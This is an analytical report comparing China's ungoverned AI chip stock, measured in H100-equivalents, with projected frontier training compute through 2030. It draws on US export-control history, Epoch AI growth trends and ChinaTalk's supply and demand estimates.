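# Whether China's ungoverned AI compute can keep pace with frontier training compute through 2030

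## What is being compared, and in what units

Computing power, or compute, is the main physical input to advanced artificial intelligence. Companies train the most capable models by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips together for months, and only a handful of firms can design or manufacture such chips. Governments have therefore come to use control over the chips to influence AI development. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and some researchers and legislators want to attach rules to the hardware itself. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in November 2026, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options in the draft are facility inspections, company attestations and location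 signals from the chip.

A rule of this kind restrains a state only if that state cannot train comparable models on other chips. Even if every new American chip blocked unapproved training runs, a developer with enough Chinese-made or smuggled chips could ignore the rule, and its burden would fall on those who complied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the present US controls: officials can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from getting the same compute through the cloud or by combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities.

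Ungoverned compute means AI chips not effectively covered by any hardware-based rule, licence condition or monitoring scheme of the governing states, which are the United States and the countries that enforce controls with it. A chip subject only to a condition that nobody can check is therefore still ungoverned. The pool is all the ungoverned compute that China could use at a given date. Frontier training compute, the other side of the comparison, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the largest AI models of that date.

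American policy writing often calls the country targeted by the controls "the adversary". *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, refers to China as "our adversary". The official phrase is "countries of concern", as in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both terms reflect the US government's standpoint. In practice the comparison is about China, the only target of the controls that both trains models near the frontier and makes AI chips in large numbers.

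### Five sources of supply

Chips made in China are the easiest to classify. Huawei, with its Ascend line, is the largest supplier, and ChinaTalk lists about ten smaller ones. Their chips need no US licence and contain no mechanism that a US agency could inspect. The US can slow production by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and memory, but no foreign rule governs what the owner of a finished chip runs on it.

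Some of these chips contain parts that Chinese firms stockpiled from abroad. Each chip has one or more dies, which are single pieces of processed silicon. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, in violation of export controls, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chinese firms also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest part in Chinese production, which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A rule on future sales cannot affect parts already in Chinese warehouses, so chips built from them belong in the pool. Adding the stockpile to Huawei's output would count these dies twice, because a die becomes compute only when it is packaged with memory, and the finished chip is already in Huawei's output.

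Smuggled chips are mostly advanced models from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Their presence in China breaks the rules, but no rule now in force gives anyone control over them once they arrive. Tracking could change that for later generations of chips, though it would do little about those already smuggled in. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes always-on, tamper-resistant mechanisms that would require a chip to prove its location in order to function. People disagree about whether manufacturers can build this. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates in a bill that would require tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America.

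Remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over the network without owning or importing them, is harder to classify. The hardware might be in Malaysia, where the local government can send inspectors and the United States can cut off the operator's supplies. For years US law made little use of that power. Exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stayed outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, repeated this in guidance dated 31 May (BIS, 2026). But US rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent time on somebody else's chips, as *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, noted in April.

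That changed on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. Operators that already supply such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", an official score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach it. Rented compute was therefore largely ungoverned until late 2026. Its status now depends on which licences BIS grants, how well it enforces the rule, and how much Chinese firms can rent in amounts below the threshold. Any total for the pool has to make clear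 whether it includes rented chips.

The same goes for licensed sales, exports of controlled chips to a Chinese buyer that the US Commerce Department has approved. On paper, these sales carry conditions. The department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, requires the exporter to list remote users in China and several other countries. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an American laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves. These controls are strongest before export. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that checking end users and end uses is nearly impossible once the chips are in the country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that mechanisms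 on the chip could let buyers prove that they are keeping to their licence. Without such proof, a licensed chip in China is hard to distinguish from an ungoverned one, but licensed chips are still worth counting separately because Washington can stop the supply at any time.

### Operations, chips and the H100-equivalent

Training compute and chips come in different units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and researchers state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. A chip has a speed, in operations per second. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another, and the share they do achieve is their utilisation. The quantities fit together as follows:

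training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using 2,788,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours for its V3 model, a figure Gregory C. Allen cited in testimony to Congress. An H800 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At full speed, those hours would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and at an illustrative utilisation of 20%, about 4 × 10²⁴. Allen pointed out that the reported hours cover only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. A country's chips also have to run those experiments and serve users.

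To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that came out in late 2022. A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100, the method of both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI specifies "dense" operations, which leaves out the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros. ChinaTalk's figures imply these conversions:

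| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| H100, H800 | Nvidia | 1 |
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |

The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, so it can understate how useful a chip is for running models, a task known as inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its arithmetic speed within US limits but giving it fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s, which equal only 223,658 H100e. But a model answering a user produces its text piece by piece, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed often determines how fast the model runs. Nvidia rates the H20's memory at about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the usual version of the H100. Measured by memory bandwidth, the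 same H20s would equal almost 1.8 million H100s, about eight times their value in H100e. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably stronger than the H100 for inference.

The mismatch is smaller for the H200, which counts as one H100e but is better at inference than the H100. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the two chips have the same logic die, but the H200 has six stacks of more advanced HBM instead of five.

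H100e is a fairer measure for training, because a training run processes many pieces of text at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy. It can still overstate a chip's usefulness for training, since peak speed doesn't account for software, reliability or the links between chips. ChinaTalk treats as an open question whether Huawei's products perform as specified.

Some forecasters instead count in B300-equivalents, named after a flagship chip of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. These do not convert to H100e at a single rate. In IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), a B30A has half the performance of a B300 and is more than 12 times as powerful as an H20. A B300 would then equal more than 24 H20s, or over 3.6 H100e. But on dense 8-bit speed, the B300 is about level with the B200, at roughly 2.5 H100e. The difference most likely comes from 4-bit arithmetic,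 which Blackwell chips perform very fast and the H100 does not support. A forecast of one million B300-equivalents could therefore mean 2.5 million H100e or more than 3.6 million, depending on the forecaster's method.

### How the ratio moves

Compute figures also divide into stocks and flows. The stock is all the working compute at a given date, and the flow is the compute added each year. The two can grow at very different rates. If a country owns 100 chips and buys 100 more every year, its stock doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third, while the flow stays constant. For the stock to keep doubling, yearly purchases must keep doubling too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. That is the growth of a flow, so comparing it with the growth of a stock would be a mistake.

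Now let the pool grow by a factor p each year and frontier training compute by a factor f. After t years the ratio of the pool to the frontier has changed by

(p / f)ᵗ

If the pool doubles every year and the frontier grows fourfold, the ratio halves each year and after four years is one sixteenth of its starting value. The result is sensitive to f. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures for frontier language models since 2020, the ratio falls to about one thirty-ninth over the same period. The ratio holds steady only when p equals f, so the break-even growth rate, the yearly frontier growth that the pool can just match, is the pool's own growth factor. If the factors vary from year to year, the total change in the ratio is the product of each year's p/f.

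The formula compares the speed of a stock of chips with the size of a training run. This works as long as utilisation, running time and the share of the pool used for one run stay roughly constant, but they can change. Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier training compute to longer runs as well as to more and better chips. A developer whose stock of chips isn't growing can also train for longer, up to a point.

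Output can rise while the ratio falls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei produces 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even on these assumptions, which it calls very aggressive, Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power to 4% and then 2%. These figures are assumed flows of new chips from two companies, so they do not measure the pool, but the same arithmetic applies to it.

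The pool can still be large enough to use even as the ratio falls. In the example of the doubling pool, China would have sixteen times its starting compute after four years and could train far larger models than before, even though the frontier would have grown 256-fold. Whether the gap widens is therefore a separate question from whether China can train a model of a given size. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), addresses the second question. It estimates that the United States would have about three times as many AI accelerators as China at the end of 2025, but argues that the decisive factor is whether China can concentrate enough of its compute in one place, which national totals don't show.

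### US chip controls, October 2022 to April 2025

The supply of foreign chips to China has followed the dates of the American rules closely.

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, including the A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which keep roughly the same arithmetic speed but have slower links to other chips.
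- **17 October 2023:** BIS extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800. It describes the aim as limiting China's ability both to buy and to make chips BIS considers "critical for military advantage". The main chip rule takes effect on 17 November, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records. Nvidia then develops the H20, legal to export from about February 2024 by the dates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.
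- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds HBM to the list of controlled items, which restricts the memory that Chinese firms can buy for chips of their own.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The next administration announces in May that it will not enforce the rule.
- **April 2025:** The Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20 and so halts its sale in China, until a series of licensing decisions from July 2025 onwards reopens part of the trade.

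## How fast frontier training compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the five largest language models at any given time has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. This is fivefold growth a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, a range that matters greatly by 2030 because five years of fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and five years of sixfold growth by almost 7,800.

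### What the measurement covers

Developers seldom publish the total compute of a training run, so analysts estimate it. They can calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, because training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of text). OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. When a company keeps its model's size secret, analysts have to work from the hardware and the running time instead, and those figures may themselves be estimates.

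The growth rate also depends on which models are included. In an analysis of models up to May 2024, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The current figure uses the five largest language models.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest of any kind | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
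| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date, and also on whether outliers are included. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of that was catching up, since they began far below the largest systems of other kinds and drew level only around 2020. Epoch AI leaves out two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which are Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate for frontier models since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

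Epoch AI summed up these results in 2024 as "4-5x/year" and checked the range against known models. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest model would have used 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. With fivefold growth, it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, which falls within that range.

The "fourfold" figure common in policy writing is the lower end of this range. It is also close to the measured rate for frontier models of all kinds, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* rounds to "around 4x/year". The two figures differ because they come from different samples of the same database.

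A bigger weakness is that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, as Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The fivefold rate is well supported up to about that point, but for 2026 it is closer to an extrapolation.

### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three components of the growth since 2018. The number of chips in a frontier run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.17-fold annual growth in training compute in the same data, because some models lack some of the figures and each trend therefore covers a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year.

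On this accounting, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, a third from training for longer and the rest from faster chips. Among the five largest models alone, more chips accounted for closer to half. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

Longer runs are the part most likely to give out first. For the five largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The limit comes from opportunity cost. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and starts training L years before it. A longer run means more computing, but it also locks in older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

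L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. Together these give an improvement of about 4.05 times a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40. The best run length is therefore 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later.

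The interval around that limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If that pace is sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best run would last less than six months. On the central estimates, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Some developers may therefore have reached it already.

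Once training runs stop getting longer, yearly growth in training compute falls by a factor of 1.4, from fivefold to about 3.6-fold or from fourfold to about 2.9-fold. Developers can make up the difference by adding chips faster, either in one data centre or across several. To sustain fivefold growth, they would have to obtain enough chips for the number in a run, weighted by speed, to grow fivefold a year instead of about 3.6-fold.

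### The supply of chips and the labs' share of it

A run draws on its developer's fleet of chips, and the fleet is part of the world's supply. The formula for training compute can be extended to show this:

training compute = world stock of compute × developer's share × fraction of its fleet in the run × utilisation × running time

The growth rate of the left side is the product of the growth rates on the right. The share, the fraction and the utilisation can't exceed 100%, and running time has the economic limit just described, so only the world stock can keep growing in the long run.

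That supply grows more slowly than frontier training compute. Chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). They grew roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush for Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports a higher rate of 3.3-fold a year, but that figure is for total capacity since 2022 and so includes the rush.

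Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Quarterly figures are also uneven. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

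If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of compute will soon grow at nearly the same rate. Cumulative sales were about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of the total were new. At 2.5-fold growth, sales would add about 33 million in 2026, and the stock would grow 2.7-fold. By 2028, the stock's annual growth would be within a few hundredths of 2.5-fold.

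Leading labs have outgrown the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the compute each lab used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users together:

| Lab | Median estimate, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
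| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figures are the most reliable, because it is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its electrical capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts a year later and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years, or slightly more than fourfold a year. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so fourfold growth means that OpenAI's share rose by about a third.

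Labs can't keep growing their compute this fast for long, because they would soon hold most of the world's supply. Epoch AI considers a case where the two leading companies hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If chip sales grow only 2.5-fold, their share reaches that level in a little over three years. Labs would reach the limit even sooner if more of them grew at this pace. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI believes were operating at the end of 2025. If all five labs quadrupled their compute every year, they would hold about nine tenths of the world's total by the end of 2027.

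Once a lab's share of the world's AI computing capacity stops rising, its own capacity can grow only as fast as the world's, so its growth slows from fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs have also reached their longest useful length, and the largest run keeps using the same fraction of the lab's capacity, training compute grows at that same rate, which is half the rate measured since 2020.

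Spending figures for 2026 do not show this slowdown yet. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May. OpenAI's plans point to somewhat slower growth, with capacity expected to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, after two years of tripling, and more efficient chips might raise growth in computing power to around 3.5-fold.

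The world's supply of compute could also grow faster, but Epoch AI already expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the labs' share of the world's compute stayed constant, this investment would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

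### Where the frontier stands now

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

To convert a run of this size into chips, suppose that it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that the chips achieve 35% of their peak speed. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The number of chips is then

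5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.35 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 170,000

Doubling the running time halves the number of chips needed. Training on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, also halves it if utilisation stays the same. Under the original assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 33,000 H100s.

The record for training compute rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, an average of 4.3-fold a year over a little more than five years. If it had grown fivefold a year since then, the largest run of December 2026 would use close to 5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would take about 1.6 million H100s running for 100 days, slightly more than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as the largest known data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

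Evidence from Anthropic suggests that leading models take much less compute to train than this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A frontier model can therefore be trained with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

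The figure covers both the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and later stages such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified this, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Including the later stages matters because, as Epoch AI notes, the first stage made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely much more on later stages, on synthetic data and on distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another. A small model distilled from a large one may still have a modest compute total that leaves out the larger run it depends on.

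"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, argues that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a training run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027, which would make that run three times as large as Grok 4's. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov has just had to revise some of them. Nesov had based an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models on the output of about 50,000 H100s, and halved it after Anthropic's disclosure.

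This evidence does not overturn Epoch AI's trend for the years it covers well. The trend follows the largest runs, and Anthropic's disclosure concerns models that are among the most capable but not the largest. But the evidence weakens the case for extending the trend from Grok 4 through 2026. If Nesov's guess is right, and the postponed run is the largest in the world when it finishes in mid-2027, the compute used in the largest run will have grown threefold in two years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

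If frontier training runs were a fifth of the assumed size, China's pool of ungoverned compute would start out five times as large relative to the frontier. Slower frontier growth would also make that ratio fall more slowly.

Developers might also choose to hold the frontier back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Labs would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but described drawbacks to using loss as the limit. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so such a limit would restrain compute only indirectly.

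### Three paths to 2030

Three growth rates cover most of this range. Fivefold a year continues the trend in the largest language models. Fourfold is the lower end of Epoch AI's interval and close to the average yearly growth in the largest training run between GPT-3 and Grok 4. At 2.5-fold, frontier training compute grows only as fast as the world's supply of chips, as it would once training runs stop getting longer and the labs' share of those chips stops rising. The table shows frontier training compute as a multiple of its level at the start of 2026.

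| End of year | 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2027 | 25 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 2028 | 125 | 64 | 16 |
| 2029 | 625 | 256 | 39 |
| 2030 | 3,125 | 1,024 | 98 |

If training compute grows from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest run at the end of 2030 would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations on the fastest path, 5 × 10²⁹ on the middle one and 5 × 10²⁸ on the slowest. Completing these runs in 100 days would take roughly 520 million, 170 million and 16 million H100e. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have bought about 2.2 billion H100e by the end of 2030. The largest run would occupy about 24% of that stock on the fastest path, 8% on the middle one and less than 1% on the slowest, roughly the share that a run like Grok 4 needed at the end of 2025.

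Runs of nearly nine months would cut the first two shares to about 9% and 3%. Even then, with fivefold growth, a single run would use almost as large a share of the world's compute as OpenAI's entire fleet made up at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 10 to 15%. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. Fivefold growth is therefore hard to sustain to 2030 without a much faster build-out of chips. Fourfold growth is demanding but possible if a leading lab gains a larger share of the world's compute and puts more of its fleet into one run.

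Growth could be slower than even the slowest path. The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year because spending has risen by about 70% a year and, according to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year. Four more years of spending growth at that rate would take yearly investment from about $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

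## What China held at the start of 2026, and how much one training run could use

At the start of 2026, China had about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory and rented roughly another million in foreign data centres. Both figures come from ChinaTalk's supply-side count, which adds up the chips Chinese companies obtained by every known route. The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

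| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The estimate for legal imports is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show their sales to China. Almost half of the legally imported compute comes from H20s. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the domestic compute, and its Ascend 910C accounts for 499,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggled and rented chips, for which ChinaTalk had to simulate totals from scattered reports.

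The overall range runs roughly from the sum of the four separate ranges' low ends to the sum of their high ends, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation narrows the range to between 2.2 and 4.0 million. ChinaTalk is more cautious and is confident only that the total is right within an order of magnitude. The count also includes chips that have since burnt out, and for several small Chinese makers it stops in mid-2025.

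Rented chips should be counted separately because nobody can add them to a cluster in China. Without them, the central estimate is 1.8 million H100e, and adding the low ends and the high ends of the other three ranges gives 1.1 to 3.0 million. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, "roughly a third" of what China has, which implies a similar total of about 2 million. However, the two results are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei volumes from Epoch AI.

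### A second estimate, from workloads

ChinaTalk also made an estimate from the demand side, based on how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need. A different writer made this estimate, and the two writers compared results only after both had finished. The second estimate was also 2.8 million H100e.

Inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance needs an estimated 237,000 H100e running continuously. If installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, meeting that demand takes 431,000 H100e of hardware.

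The training estimate starts from DeepSeek's V3 run and scales it up to about twenty companies and state bodies, which gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months of the year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so China would need 128,000 H100e for training. The two parts of the estimate add up to about 558,000 H100e. The estimate then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve, between runs or not yet installed. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million H100e.

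The total depends heavily on the 20% used in that last division. At 10% it would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The division also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. On average, 237,000 chips are running inference and about 34,000 are training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e.

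Another weak point is ChinaTalk's assumption that chips serving business customers process 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. Chinese officials put the country's usage at 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). At the assumed rate, that traffic would occupy 5.2 million H100e, nearly twice the estimated stock.

Current systems are much faster than this. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly V4 Flash, DeepSeek's lighter model, and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran the larger V4 Pro. At those rates, processing 100 trillion tokens a day would take between 94,000 and 516,000 Ascends, or at most about 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figure for installed inference chips is therefore plausible in size, even though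 one of the rates used to calculate it is far too low.

The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is therefore weak evidence for the specific figure of 2.8 million. The demand-side work makes a total of a few hundred thousand H100e unlikely, because the known workloads need more compute than that, but it cannot distinguish 1.5 million from 5 million.

### The official Chinese total

China's government publishes its own total for what it calls intelligent computing, which was 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025 (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave the figure in a speech at the China Development Forum, which Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026) dates to 23 March. The agency repeated it in its yearly report on digital development, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent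 computing power* (2026).

To convert this into chips, one has to know the number format. If the official total is a 16-bit figure, dividing it by the H100's peak speed at 16 bits gives

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 million H100e

This is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. On the 8-bit reading, which doubles the H100's speed, the total would be only 0.8 million, below the range. The 16-bit reading is more likely, because CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, labels the March 2026 total of 1,880 exaFLOPS as FP16, meaning 16-bit.

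The official total calls for caution because it rose so quickly. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaFLOPS, also labelled FP16, for June 2025. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. To reach 1,590 through new installations alone, China would have had to add about 0.8 million H100e in six months, almost as much as all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count. Part of the increase probably came from officials including data centres that earlier totals had missed. It is also unclear whether owners of smuggled chips report them. If they do not, the official total should be compared only with ChinaTalk's legal and domestic chips, which total about 1.4 million H100e.

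All these estimates are compatible with a stock of 1.5 to 2 million H100e inside China, and 1.8 million is a reasonable starting value. The true figure could be well outside that range, mainly because of smuggling.

### How the stock ages

Chips leave the stock when they fail or when they no longer earn enough to cover the cost of their electricity and space. Smuggled chips may fail sooner because Nvidia does not service them. According to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

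Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. At 16-bit precision, the A100 of 2020 performs 0.78 trillion operations per joule, the H100 1.41 trillion and the B200 2.25 trillion, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). An A100 therefore uses nearly three times as much electricity as a B200 for the same calculation. This gives an American company that is short of power and can buy B200s good reason to replace its A100s, but a Chinese company that can't buy B200s has much less reason to do so, particularly where power is cheap. Electricity in Hohhot, the Inner Mongolian city that administers the Horinger data-centre area, is among the cheapest in China, according to *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* (Zheng and Mou), an article on the city's computing industry.

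The stock is also fairly new. The A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought before the end of 2023 make up about 12% of the 1.8 million H100e. Most of the rest dates from 2024 and 2025.

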